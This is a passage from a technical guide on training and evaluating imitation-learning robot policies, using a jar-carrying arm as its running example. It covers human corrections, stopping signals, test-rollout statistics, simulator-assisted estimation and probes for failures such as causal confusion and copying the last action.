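In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence for using corrections on robots. They trained policies for eight tasks, then added either 100 demonstrations or 100 rollouts in which an operator took over when the robot was about to fail. They collected the corrections over four rounds and retrained after each round. In separate tests without an operator, the demonstrations raised success by 32.7 percentage points on average, and the corrections by 68.3. On a simulated task with a fridge and a radio, extra demonstrations lowered success from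 39.6% to 30.4%, while corrections raised it to 90%. Both methods had the same number of rollouts, but an operator waiting to take over has to watch each one in full.

In *Pixel-UMI* (2026), a robot's average progress on folding boxes and hanging jackets rose from 7% to 51% after one round of corrections and to 80% after two. It was still rising steeply when the experiment ended. *Pixel-UMI* predicts that longer tasks will need more rounds, because each round lets the policy get further and exposes mistakes at later stages. A team that stops after two rounds on such a task may never have corrected mistakes in its final stages.

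The chess study by Kripner and Straka is a counterexample. They replaced the human operator with an automatic coach in the simulator. When the king began to tilt, a grasp missed, or a forward simulation predicted a fall, a scripted expert took over, regrasped or placed the king, and returned control to the policy. They then trained on about 1,000 coached rollouts plus the original 1,000 demonstrations. With a method that labels each moment by whether it went better than expected, success rose from 30% to 35% on a hard set of moves but fell from 50% to 46% on an easy set. Imitating only the successful coached rollouts gave 29% on the hard set.

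One possible reason is that the coach added little that was new, because the demonstrations already included recoveries in which the scripted expert missed a grasp, reopened the gripper and tried again. Kripner and Straka also collected all the corrections from one policy, whereas Ai and colleagues kept correcting updated policies. The result covers one task and an artificial coach, so it is weak evidence against human corrections. But a team that had tested only the hard moves would have seen a statistically significant gain and might have collected another round of corrections.

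### Fewer takeovers

Teams often watch the intervention rate, the share of rollouts in which the supervisor takes over. Ai and colleagues found that the time under human control per rollout fell by 72% over four rounds. Success in the separate tests also rose, so the fall here was a sign of real improvement.

The rate can also fall because the supervisor is tired. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 rollouts would fail without help:

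| Per 1,000 rollouts | Alert supervisor | Tired supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Would fail without help | 100 | 100 |
| Supervisor takes over in time | 90 | 40 |
| Fail anyway | 10 | 60 |

The intervention rate drops from 9% to 4%, although the policy is the same. A supervisor who has come to trust the arm could produce the same numbers. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) describes constant monitoring as a heavy burden and people's judgement of when to step in as unreliable. Counting missed failures along with takeovers would reveal the problem here, since the total stays at 100. The total can still mislead if a nervous supervisor takes over when the arm would have recovered by itself.

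The correction rate can also rise because the policy has improved. If the arm used to fail at the grasp and now gets to the shelf, it may need help at a stage it had never reached before.

*Reward-DAgger* (2026) reports two measures that are easy to confuse: the policy's success when it acts alone, and return on human effort, which compares the combined success of the policy and human with the amount of help needed. A robot arm that succeeds alone in 80% of rollouts reaches 98% if a supervisor rescues nine in ten of the rest, but its success rate falls back to 80% if the team freezes the policy and deploys it without the supervisor.

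### Fewer requests for help

Some systems, such as ThriftyDAgger, let the robot decide when to ask for help. The robot asks when a situation is novel or risky. A situation is novel if several policies, each trained on a different random sample of the data, disagree about what to do, and risky if a learned estimate gives the robot a low chance of finishing the task. The user chooses a target rate, such as help on 10% of decisions, and the system sets the novelty and risk thresholds so that 10% of the situations visited so far exceed each one. If the team keeps updating the thresholds, the query rate mostly reflects the target and is weak evidence of whether the policy has improved.

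A low query rate can also come from overconfidence. If no recording contains a hand reaching across the bench, all the policies may predict that the arm should continue, and it won't request a correction. Gao and colleagues note that the method depends on the accuracy of both its novelty and risk estimates. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) instead trains a gate to predict when the human would step in, so that requests decline as the policy's actions come to match the human's. A gate trained on a tired supervisor's decisions would probably learn to miss the failures that the supervisor missed.

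*Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) measures a situation's novelty by its distance from its fifth-nearest neighbour in the labelled data. The system requests a label when that distance exceeds a fixed threshold, which is a chosen quantile of the distances in the first policy's rollouts. As the labelled data cover more situations, fewer exceed the threshold. Recalculating it for each new policy would keep the query rate roughly constant, so the rate could no longer indicate when to stop.

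Conformal prediction guarantees a limit on the query rate only if new situations are statistically interchangeable with those used for calibration. Firouzkouhi and colleagues acknowledge that this condition fails here, because the policy keeps changing and situations within a rollout depend on one another.

Their experiments show that how often a policy asks for help can be a poor guide to its skill. On a simulated pushing task, all their runs came within 5% of the expert's average reward, but at least half the queries came after that point. A team waiting for the queries to taper off would have wasted much of the expert's time. On the same task, ThriftyDAgger with the largest starting dataset asked for about 1,290 labels in 2,000 steps, yet only one run in five came that close to the expert. In pilot tests, an older method called LazyDAgger often stopped asking and stopped improving.

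Distance also can't detect an arm that never leaves its rest position. Every recording starts in that position, so the arm's distance from the recorded data stays very low and doesn't trigger a request for help.

Sekhari and colleagues use a rule with a better theoretical basis. Their learner queries the demonstrator when its preferred action's lead over the alternatives is small compared with how much the models that still fit the earlier labels could disagree. A low query rate then means that few plausible models would change the decision. But this guarantee fails if no model in the class matches the demonstrator.

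### Labelling a random sample

A more direct signal is how often the operator disagrees with the policy in situations the policy itself reaches, which is the d in the bound uHd. The team runs the newest policy without help, picks situations at random from its rollouts, and asks the operator what they would have done. For continuous actions, the team counts only differences larger than a set tolerance. Random selection matters because labels from takeovers or requests cover only the situations that a supervisor or gate picked out. This check would catch the motionless arm, since the operator would say it should move.

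The labels can still be wrong. Hoque and colleagues point out that people find it hard to judge the right action in unfamiliar situations without taking control themselves. An operator who sees the arm's choice before answering may also tend to agree with it, so the team should hide that choice. Because d is an average, it can fall while a rare, irreversible mistake remains.

For the jar arm, corrections should stop mainly when the success rate without a supervisor has levelled off over at least two rounds. If disagreement between the operator and the policy has also levelled off at a low rate, more corrections of the same kind probably won't help much. If disagreement remains high, the operator may be reacting to something the policy can't see, in which case another camera would be more useful than another round of corrections.

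Small gains can justify collecting more corrections. At 1,000 rollouts a day, cutting drops from 12 to 10 per 1,000 saves about 730 jars a year, which may easily be worth a day of the operator's time. But a few dozen test rollouts can't detect such a small difference.

### A learner that never stops asking

Cohen and colleagues avoid choosing a stopping point. Their imitator, introduced in the first section, keeps learning and asks the demonstrator when plausible models of the demonstrator disagree. They prove that the expected sum of the cubes of its asking probabilities is finite, so asking must become rarer but may never stop. For example, the probability could fall as 1/√t, where t is the number of decisions so far. After a million decisions, which take the jar arm ten days, it would still be asking about 100 times a day.

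The safety argument holds as long as the true demonstrator is among the plausible models. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, which can't exceed the demonstrator's own probability, p. The imitator also asks for help with probability θ, and the demonstrator may then choose the same action, which adds θp. The action's total probability is therefore at most (1 + θ)p. Over a whole rollout, the probability of any event is at most its probability under the demonstrator multiplied by the product of the (1 + θ) factors from each step. If the asking probabilities never add up to more than 2, that product is below 7.4. The operator's 4 blows per million rollouts could then become at most about 30, and the probability of anything the operator never does would stay at zero.

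Cohen and colleagues' own theorem sets no such limit on asking the demonstrator, and its bound is far weaker. With the settings of their restaurant example and equal prior weights on all models, the bound is useful only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is below about e^(−6×10¹⁶). The theorem is better used as proof that such a guarantee can exist than as a source of numbers for a safety case.

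The result assumes that the list of models includes the true demonstrator and that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. The second assumption fails if colleagues keep further from the arm when they know it is acting alone. The developers must also choose a cutoff, α, for which models count as plausible. The chance of ever dropping the true demonstrator's model is at most α/w, where w is that model's initial weight. Nobody knows w in advance, and although a smaller α lowers this bound, it also makes the imitator ask the demonstrator more often.

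Freezing the policy and no longer letting it ask the operator removes the protection that asking provided. Suppose a sleeve appears near the jar, and two models remain plausible. One gives a 99% probability to stopping and 1% to carrying on, and the other gives the reverse. The imitator uses the lower probability for each action, so it stops 1% of the time, carries on 1% of the time and asks the operator the other 98%. If the first model is correct, the operator says to stop 99% of the time when asked, so the arm carries on in about 2% of cases overall. Without an operator, the obvious fix is to scale the remaining probabilities up to 50% each. The arm then carries on half the time, about 25 times as often as before.

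The team could instead have the arm hold still whenever it would have asked. This keeps the cautious probabilities for its other actions, but it helps only if holding still is safe, and the arm may spend much of its day waiting. The team could also stop the learning but keep someone on call. Hoque and colleagues used ThriftyDAgger this way and, with the human's help, reached 100% success on both a simulated and a physical task. The team has to test the policy with whichever fallback it chooses, because rollouts with an operator answering questions would never reveal the 50% figure.

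## How many test rollouts, and what they show

After training, shortlisting checkpoints and collecting corrections, the team still has to estimate p(π, C), the candidate's success rate under its operating conditions, by running the policy and counting successes. The estimate is only reliable if the tests are run well, so this section covers the test procedure before the arithmetic.

### Running the test

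The team starts by freezing the candidate, along with its chunk length, controller gains and camera settings.

Next, the team writes down the operating conditions and the success criteria. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and tip the cup over while setting it down. Two called this a failure and the third called it a success. The paper recommends that the person who designed the behaviour write the criteria and that someone else do the grading, which makes ambiguous wording easier to spot. For the jar arm, the criterion could be "the jar stands upright and unbroken on the shelf within 60 seconds, and the arm has touched nothing else".

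The time limit on a rollout can change the measured success rate a lot. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, Toyota Research Institute, 2025) reports that policies turned a mug upright more often on the real robot than in simulation. The simulator cut rollouts off at a fixed time, while human operators let the robot finish. When the team applied the simulator's limit to the real rollouts, success fell to a similarly low level.

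The starting situations should be a random sample of the operating conditions. In a shirt-folding test by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, two policies always succeeded from three of the five starting positions and mostly failed from a fourth. A team that chose its own starting positions could have reported almost any success rate. After a computer picks a position at random, the operator can reproduce it by lining up the live camera view with a reference image.

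If there are several candidate policies, each should start from the same set of situations. The TRI team ran its policies in bundles. Each bundle used one starting situation and ran the policies in random order, so that changes in the light affected them all about equally. The evaluators didn't know which policy was running.

Grading errors matter more when failures are rare. Different people regraded about 27% of the TRI team's nearly 2,700 real rollouts and disagreed with 2.31% of the success labels. Errors at that rate hardly affect a comparison between success rates of 50% and 70%, but the jar arm drops only about 1% of its jars, so they could hide its failures or more than double the number recorded. Broken glass is easy to recognise, but the grader may need a photograph to judge whether a jar is fully on the shelf.

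Finally, the grader records the stage at which each failure occurred. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two policies for putting an energy bar on a tray. The first succeeded in 13 of 20 rollouts and the second in 14. When the first policy failed, it had usually failed to grasp the bar or dropped it. The second picked up the bar every time but sometimes put it in the wrong place. If the task used glass jars, the first policy would break far more of them. Recording the stage also helps to diagnose a low success rate. One of the TRI team's policies succeeded in 33.5% of 200 simulated rollouts, and in 89 of its 133 failures the robot never left its starting position.

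### What a perfect score proves

Suppose the jar arm succeeds in all 20 test rollouts. A policy that fails one time in ten would do this 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), so a perfect score doesn't rule out a fairly bad policy.

The Clopper–Pearson interval gives exact bounds on the true success rate. For k successes in n rollouts, the lower bound is the success rate at which k or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper bound is the rate at which k or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. Whatever the true rate is, at least 95% of such tests produce an interval that contains it. When every rollout succeeds, the lower bound p satisfies pⁿ = 0.025, which gives 83% for n = 20.

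| Successes | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 19% to 81% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 18 of 20 | 68% to 99% |
| 20 of 20 | 83% to 100% |
| 90 of 100 | 82% to 95% |
| 990 of 1,000 | 98.2% to 99.5% |

Most published tests are near the top of this table. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, found 39 papers that stated how many real trials they ran per task or condition, and the most common number was 10. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, also uses 10 episodes per task, but recommends at least 100 for drawing conclusions about a single task.

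A team that only needs to show that the success rate is high enough can put the whole 5% error on the lower side, so the lower bound p after n straight successes satisfies pⁿ = 0.05. Then 59 straight successes support a claim of at least 95% reliability at 95% confidence, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A claim of at least 99% reliability takes 299 straight successes. If n rollouts produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. Showing that the arm hits someone at most once per million rollouts would therefore take about three million rollouts without a hit, or eight years of operation.

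The team can allow for a failure, but it has to plan for one in advance. At most one failure in 93 rollouts also supports a claim of 95% reliability. Suppose the team plans 59 rollouts with no failures allowed, sees one failure, and only then decides to continue to 93. A policy with exactly 95% reliability now has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.5%.

The limit for dropped jars was 15 per 1,000, and the new policy's true rate was 10. If a test of 1,000 rollouts produces 10 drops, the one-sided upper bound is about 17 per 1,000, so the test doesn't yet show that the policy meets the limit. With 18 drops in 1,800 rollouts, the bound falls to 14.8. The arm can run 1,800 rollouts in two days, but a few more drops through bad luck would still put the bound above the limit.

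### Repeated situations count for less

These formulas assume that the rollouts are independent draws from the operating conditions. Suppose the team runs the jar arm ten times from each of five starting positions, and all 50 rollouts succeed. The formula for 50 independent rollouts gives a lower bound of 93%. But if the starting position entirely determines the outcome, the team has only five independent results, all successes, and the lower bound is 48%.

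Outcomes from the same starting position are usually partly correlated. A common approximation for the equivalent number of independent rollouts divides the total by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of rollouts per starting position and r is the correlation between outcomes from the same position. With 100 rollouts, ten per position, and r = 0.5, the test is about as informative as 18 independent rollouts. Drawing 100 positions and using each once would be better.

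The same problem arises with objects. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* calculates that a team needs about 93 different objects to estimate success on unfamiliar objects with a margin of 10 percentage points, and says that this margin depends on the number of objects, not the number of rollouts. Of the 40 papers in the survey that report how many unseen objects they tested, half used ten or fewer. If the jar arm's operating conditions include "any glass jar up to one litre", a thousand rollouts with the same jar would be weak evidence of how the arm handles other jars.

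Rollouts can also affect one another. If the arm puts one jar too close to the middle of the shelf, the next has less room. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated factory robots do a series of jobs without a reset, therefore either treats each whole run as the statistical unit or requires an adjustment for the dependence between jobs. It also warns that these adjustments can be unreliable with few runs. If the jar arm's 1,800 rollouts were done in two days, they would share just two morning camera calibrations and perhaps a single operator. Spreading them over ten days would take little extra effort and make the result more convincing.

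### The cost of comparing two policies

Comparing policies takes more rollouts because both results are uncertain. For two policies with success rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed for each is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 comes from accepting a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none and a 20% chance of missing a real one of this size. For 60% against 70%, the formula gives 353 rollouts per policy, and a slightly more careful version gives 356. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of rollouts needed, so small improvements take many rollouts to confirm. Telling 12 drops per 1,000 from 10 would take about 43,000 rollouts per policy, or 43 days for each at the jar arm's speed.

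Testing both policies from the same starting situations can reduce the number of rollouts needed, unless their outcomes are unrelated. Only the situations where one policy succeeds and the other fails then help tell them apart. If the outcomes differ in 30% of situations, 234 matched pairs are enough to tell a 60% success rate from a 70% one. For a difference of 20 percentage points, the same assumption gives the 57 pairs that *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends. The survey acknowledges that the 30% is an assumption, because the literature doesn't report how often policies disagree.

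### Stopping early without cheating

Applying an ordinary significance test before all 356 planned rollouts per policy are done is a mistake, because each extra test is another chance of a false positive. If two policies are equally good and a team applies a 5% test after each of ten equal batches, there is about a 19% chance that at least one test shows a difference. Adding rollouts after an inconclusive test and testing again causes the same problem.

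A sequential test allows for repeated looks. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe one that keeps a running measure of evidence, X, which starts at 1. After each pair of rollouts, the team updates it:

X ← X × [1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)]

Here r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies, between 0 and 1, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that can depend only on earlier rollouts. The team stops and declares the new policy better if X reaches 20.

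With ξ fixed at 0.5 and scores of 1 for success and 0 for failure, X is multiplied by 1.5 when only the new policy succeeds (a win) and by 0.5 when only the old one does (a loss). X passes 20 after eight wins with no losses, or after ten wins with one loss.

X behaves like a gambler's money. If the new policy is no better than the old one, each bet is fair or unfavourable, and a gambler who makes only such bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20. So the chance of wrongly concluding that the new policy is better is at most 5%, however often the team checks the results. The real method adjusts ξ as results come in, so that X grows faster when the new policy is better.

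*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a test called STEP. Evaluators set a maximum number of rollouts, and a computer works out in advance which combinations of successes justify stopping at each point. STEP uses the allowed error more fully than earlier sequential tests and needed up to 32% fewer rollouts.

STEP was applied to two checkpoints from one training run for folding a towel. The earlier one succeeded in 56% of 50 rollouts and the later one in 92%, although their held-out squared errors differed by only 16%. With a maximum of 50 rollouts per checkpoint, STEP would have stopped after 19 of each. Raising the maximum to 500 would have required only four more rollouts of each. But the 50 rollouts came from five starting positions, each repeated ten times, so the result is better evidence about those positions than about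 towel folding in general.

Smaller differences still need long tests. In one experiment, a robot putting a carrot on a plate succeeded 68% of the time when distracting objects were rare and 59% when they were more common. After 100 rollouts in each condition, none of the sequential tests had reached a decision. If those were the true rates, the team would have needed to allow for about 500.

Scoring partial progress can save much more. *Beyond Binary Success* reanalysed the TRI team's results on ten difficult tasks, five simulated and five real, using the share of each task's steps that the robot completed:

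| | Planned rollouts | Sequential test on success or failure (STEP) | Sequential test on partial progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Real robots | 500 | 376 | 286 |

The saving on real robots was 43%, even though one of the five tasks used its whole budget without a decision.

A policy can make more progress without succeeding more often, though. In a pancake task that Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested, one policy picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23 rollouts, but completed the task in only 4. Partial scores help developers choose what to work on. For the release decision, dropping a jar at the edge of the shelf counts the same as dropping it at the bench, because the jar breaks either way.

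A sequential comparison tends to stop when the winner has been lucky, so the winner's observed success rate is usually too high and the ordinary Clopper–Pearson interval is no longer valid. To estimate that rate reliably, the team needs either an interval designed for early stopping or a separate test with a fixed number of rollouts.

### The best of twelve

The same kind of luck affects the choice of a checkpoint. Suppose twelve checkpoints all succeed 60% of the time, and the team tests each in 25 rollouts. Chance will give the scores a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. The highest of twelve such scores is on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, so the team will choose a checkpoint that scored about 76% but will succeed 60% of the time in use.

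Picking the winner does no harm here because the checkpoints are equally good, but reporting its 76% as an estimate of its true success rate would be a mistake. Running more rollouts per checkpoint and comparing fewer candidates both reduce the exaggeration. With 100 rollouts each, the best of twelve would score about 68%. The best of the five checkpoints on the jar arm's shortlist would also score about 68% with 50 rollouts each.

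The remedy is to test the chosen checkpoint again, using new rollouts and newly drawn starting situations, and to report only the second result. For the jar arm, the first stage would take 250 rollouts and the second about 1,800. The second stage gets more because releasing a checkpoint that breaks the limit is a more serious mistake than choosing a slightly worse one.

If a candidate fails the second test and the team tries another from the shortlist, and then a third, the chance that one passes by luck increases. Dividing the 5% error between the three attempts corrects for this, but a claim of 95% reliability then takes 80 straight successes instead of 59. The TRI team used the same method, called the Bonferroni correction, when it compared several policies on one task. Twelve checkpoints make 66 possible pairs, so each comparison would have to meet a threshold of about 0.08%. Shortlisting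 before testing reduces the number of comparisons.

### Adding simulated rollouts

Simulated rollouts are easy to run in large numbers, but a policy's success rate in simulation can be very different from its success rate on the real robot. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated rollouts and 47 of 50 on the real arm. Running 50,000 simulated rollouts would have measured the simulated success rate very precisely without correcting that difference.

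Prediction-powered inference uses real rollouts to correct the simulator. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied it to robot arms. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Draw starting situations at random from the operating conditions, and run the policy from each of them in the simulator.
2. Choose a small number of them at random, and run these on the real robot as well.
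3. In these pairs, subtract the simulated result from the real one and average the differences. This average is called the rectifier.
4. Add the rectifier to the average result of the remaining simulated rollouts.

Suppose the jar arm's team, early in development, has 100 pairs and 2,000 further simulated rollouts. In the pairs, the policy succeeds 80 times on the real arm and 88 times in the simulator, so the rectifier is −8 percentage points. If the policy succeeds in 90% of the further simulated rollouts, its estimated success rate on the real arm is 82%. The correction removes the simulator's average bias, whatever its size.

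Simulated rollouts improve precision more when they fail in the same situations as the real ones. If the real and simulated outcomes differ in 12 of the 100 pairs, the combined estimate is as precise as one from about 135 real rollouts. If they differ in 24, it is only as precise as one from 67, so the team would have done better to ignore the simulator. The average success rates are 80% and 88% in both cases, so similar averages don't guarantee that the simulator improves precision.

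Control variates are a closely related method. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, multiply every simulated result by a weight, β, which shrinks towards zero when the simulator is uninformative. With n pairs, k further simulated rollouts and the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × [1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)] × (variance of a single real result)

where ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated results. In the jar example, the two methods compare as follows:

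| Pairs that disagree | Correlation (ρ) | Worth in real rollouts, prediction-powered inference | Worth in real rollouts, control variates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 100 | 0.58 | 135 | 148 |
| 24 of 100 | 0.12 | 67 | 101 |

The square in the formula makes moderate correlations disappointing. Even with unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.5 removes only a quarter of the variance.

In published results, the simulator saved more real trials when its scores correlated more strongly with real ones. Badithela and colleagues took a policy trained to pick up a tomato and tested it on about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, and using the simulator saved just over 25% of the real trials. For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was about 20%. When they left out the second policy's hardest starting position,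 the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulator stopped helping.

Luo and colleagues report a much larger gain for cars. They estimated the average distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections, using a simulator that reconstructed the actual scenes from recorded drives. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.995, and 138 real events paired with simulations gave as precise an estimate as 807 real events alone. On a four-legged robot, where the correlation was 0.07, the gain was negligible. They then trained a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but training used 50 of their 200 pairs. Testing a policy on a new jar in a new position is probably closer to the robot cases than to replaying a recorded drive.

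Control-variate intervals are less dependable, even though they look better in the table. The team has to estimate both β and the variance from the same few pairs, and can end up too confident. In tests by Badithela and colleagues, control-variate intervals sometimes contained the true value less often as the number of simulated rollouts grew. Their own method guarantees its stated confidence for any number of pairs, if the starting situations are independent draws from the same distribution. For a release decision, that guarantee matters more than a somewhat narrower interval.

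A learned world model could replace the simulator. It predicts future camera images from the current image and the robot's actions, so nobody has to build the scene by hand. But it can hallucinate, and if it was trained mostly on successful demonstrations, it might show the jar rising with the gripper when the real gripper would have missed it. The same pairing would correct the average error, but Badithela and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

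None of these methods helps much when failures are rare. If the arm drops 1% of its jars, 100 pairs will contain about one real drop, far too few to tell whether the simulator can predict drops. Luo and colleagues also note that their method estimates averages and may miss the extreme cases that matter for safety. The team will still need close to the full 1,800 real rollouts to show that the arm meets its limit of 15 drops per 1,000.

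## Testing conditions the demonstrations do not contain

Like held-out demonstrations, the 1,800 test rollouts will miss most rare situations. A situation that comes up once in 10,000 rollouts probably won't appear in the test, but the arm will encounter it about every ten days in use. Ordinary rollouts also can't show why a policy succeeds. If the shelf was on the left in every recording and every test, an arm that looks for the shelf and an arm that always swings left will get the same score.

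An off-distribution probe deliberately puts the policy in a situation that the demonstrations do not contain. The team cannot test every such situation, so it needs a reason to choose some over others. Known ways imitation goes wrong are a good starting point, because each predicts a particular failure. The team should also decide in advance what counts as passing. The arm should still deliver its jar within the operating conditions, but stopping safely may be enough outside them.

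### Cues that accompany the right action

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that can see the dashboard learns to brake whenever the light is on. This fits the recordings well but fails on the road, where the light comes on only after the policy has braked. Treating something that merely accompanies the right action as its cause is called causal confusion. A policy trained with the dashboard hidden has to respond to pedestrians instead of the light.

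Held-out error can't reveal the mistake, because the light is just as reliable in the held-out recordings. De Haan and colleagues trained policies to play the Atari game Pong, with and without a symbol on the screen that showed the previous action. The policies that saw the symbol had lower validation loss but played worse. In an earlier driving study that they cite, a policy that saw the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better than one that didn't. But it scored about half as high for distance driven and had about twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied widely.

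The probe changes the suspected cue by hand and leaves everything the demonstrator would respond to unchanged. Recordings show P(brake | light on), the chance that the demonstrator brakes when the light is on, which is close to 1. The probe measures the policy's P(brake | do(light on)), the chance that it brakes when someone else switches the light on. A good driver would be no more likely than usual to brake then. The jar arm might have a lamp on its gripper that lights up when the gripper closes, in view of the wrist camera. The team could tape over the lamp, and in a separate test switch it on while the gripper is open. An arm that relies on the lamp will fail to close when the lamp is covered or close on air when it is switched on.

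Ten suspected cues can be hidden in 1,024 combinations. To avoid testing them all, De Haan and colleagues train one network to work with any subset of its inputs. They run it with various subsets and fit a linear regression of reward on which inputs were visible. A negative weight marks a harmful input. Because the regression has only one weight per input, it can miss cues that mislead only in combination. The method also requires a network trained with inputs missing, because hiding an input from an ordinary policy puts it in an unfamiliar situation.

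Before testing on the robot, a team can use recordings to look for irrelevant features that the policy may depend on. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, mask regions of the camera image and measure how much each one influences the predicted action. The share of influence coming from irrelevant features predicted how well policies generalised. A team is likely to find such features, since *What Matters, When?* (2026) cites evidence that ACT, one of the policy types Cowling tested, can exploit irrelevant objects in the scene.

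### Repeating the last action

The demonstrator's previous action is a misleading cue in many tasks. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car waiting at a red light. A policy that repeats the demonstrator's last action is right except at the moment the light turns green. When it drives alone, it never starts moving. A policy that sees two successive camera frames can often infer the demonstrator's last action, so it can learn this shortcut.

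Wen and colleagues measured the habit by training a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. In all six simulated tasks, the policy's actions were easier to predict than the demonstrator's. For a hopping robot, the squared prediction error for the policy was about an eighth of that for the demonstrator. Policies that were more predictable relative to their demonstrators tended to earn less reward. One simulated walker fell because its knee kept repeating the same movement.

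To test for copying, the team has to make the right action change abruptly. While the arm carries a jar, a tester can slide a padded board into its path and time how long the arm takes to change course. The operator should repeat the test while controlling the arm remotely, for comparison. The tester should vary when the board appears, because an arm that carries out actions in chunks will respond late at some points even if it isn't copying.

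*Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) finds the opposite fault in recent diffusion policies, which often make too little use of past actions. Such a policy might react promptly to the board but fail to track which of two identical jars it has already moved. If the job requires memory, the team also needs a probe for this fault.

### Staying still because the data stay still

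If recordings mostly show stopped cars staying stopped, a policy can learn to treat low speed as a cue not to accelerate. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, call this the inertia problem. They attributed a failed rollout to it if the simulated car stood still without trying to use the throttle for at least 8 seconds before time ran out. The share of rollouts that failed this way grew as they added training data. Training the network to also predict the car's speed from the image raised the success rate, but some cars still got stuck.

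Cowling's resting arms had a similar fault at the start of the task, but a policy can get stuck at any pause. To test for this, a tester could block the arm's path at several stages of the delivery, wait 10 or 60 seconds, clear the way, and time how long the arm takes to move again.

Codevilla and colleagues compared two models that differed only in the random seed used for training. In dense traffic, one was more likely to hit other vehicles, while the other tended to stop unnecessarily and run out of time. A deployment team therefore has to test the exact checkpoint it intends to release.

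### Changing one factor at a time

Probes based on known mechanisms can miss weaknesses that nobody suspected. Single-factor benchmarks test more broadly by changing only one part of a familiar task. Several build on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The original LIBERO is a weak test of unfamiliar conditions because its test tasks differ from the training tasks only in small shifts in where objects start.

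Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models under seven kinds of change. Here are the success rates of three of them, in percent:

| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
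| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

The models look similar in the original conditions but have very different weaknesses. The camera scores partly reflect the size of the changes, which included moving the camera to as much as twice its usual distance. A team with a camera bolted to the wall would need to test much smaller shifts.

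A high score under a changed condition can also be misleading. OpenVLA-OFT coped well with reworded instructions, but when Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, its success rate on one of the four groups of tasks hardly changed. When they named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry on with the original task. The policy had seemed robust to rewording because it largely ignored the instructions. *CofactVLA* (2026) calls this causal confusion and describes policies that grasp the most eye-catching object whatever the instruction. The team should therefore pair each change that should not affect the policy's behaviour with one that should. If the jar arm passes with a new wall colour, the team should also move the shelf and check that the arm adjusts to its new position.

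In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that models with over 90% success on the original tasks fell to nearly zero when objects moved or the task changed slightly. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded once the object was more than 0.2 length units from its usual place, while the newer π0.5 still had some success up to about 0.4. When the researchers removed the object, the arm still reached for the object's usual position and closed its gripper.

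Two changes together can do more harm than their separate effects suggest. Suppose the jar arm succeeds in 96% of rollouts normally, 72% in dim light and 48% with the camera moved. The arm keeps three-quarters of its successes in dim light and half with the camera moved, so if the effects were independent, it would succeed in 36% of rollouts with both changes. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT about 2,000 times per condition and found that it consistently succeeded less often under pairs of changes than this calculation predicts. Single-factor scores can therefore lead to an overestimate of how often the arm will succeed when the lamp fails and someone has also knocked the camera.

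Later models do better. In October 2026, *ΔWAM* reported 87.8% success across the LIBERO-Plus changes, compared with 98.2% in the original conditions, though changed viewpoints and large rearrangements of objects remain difficult.

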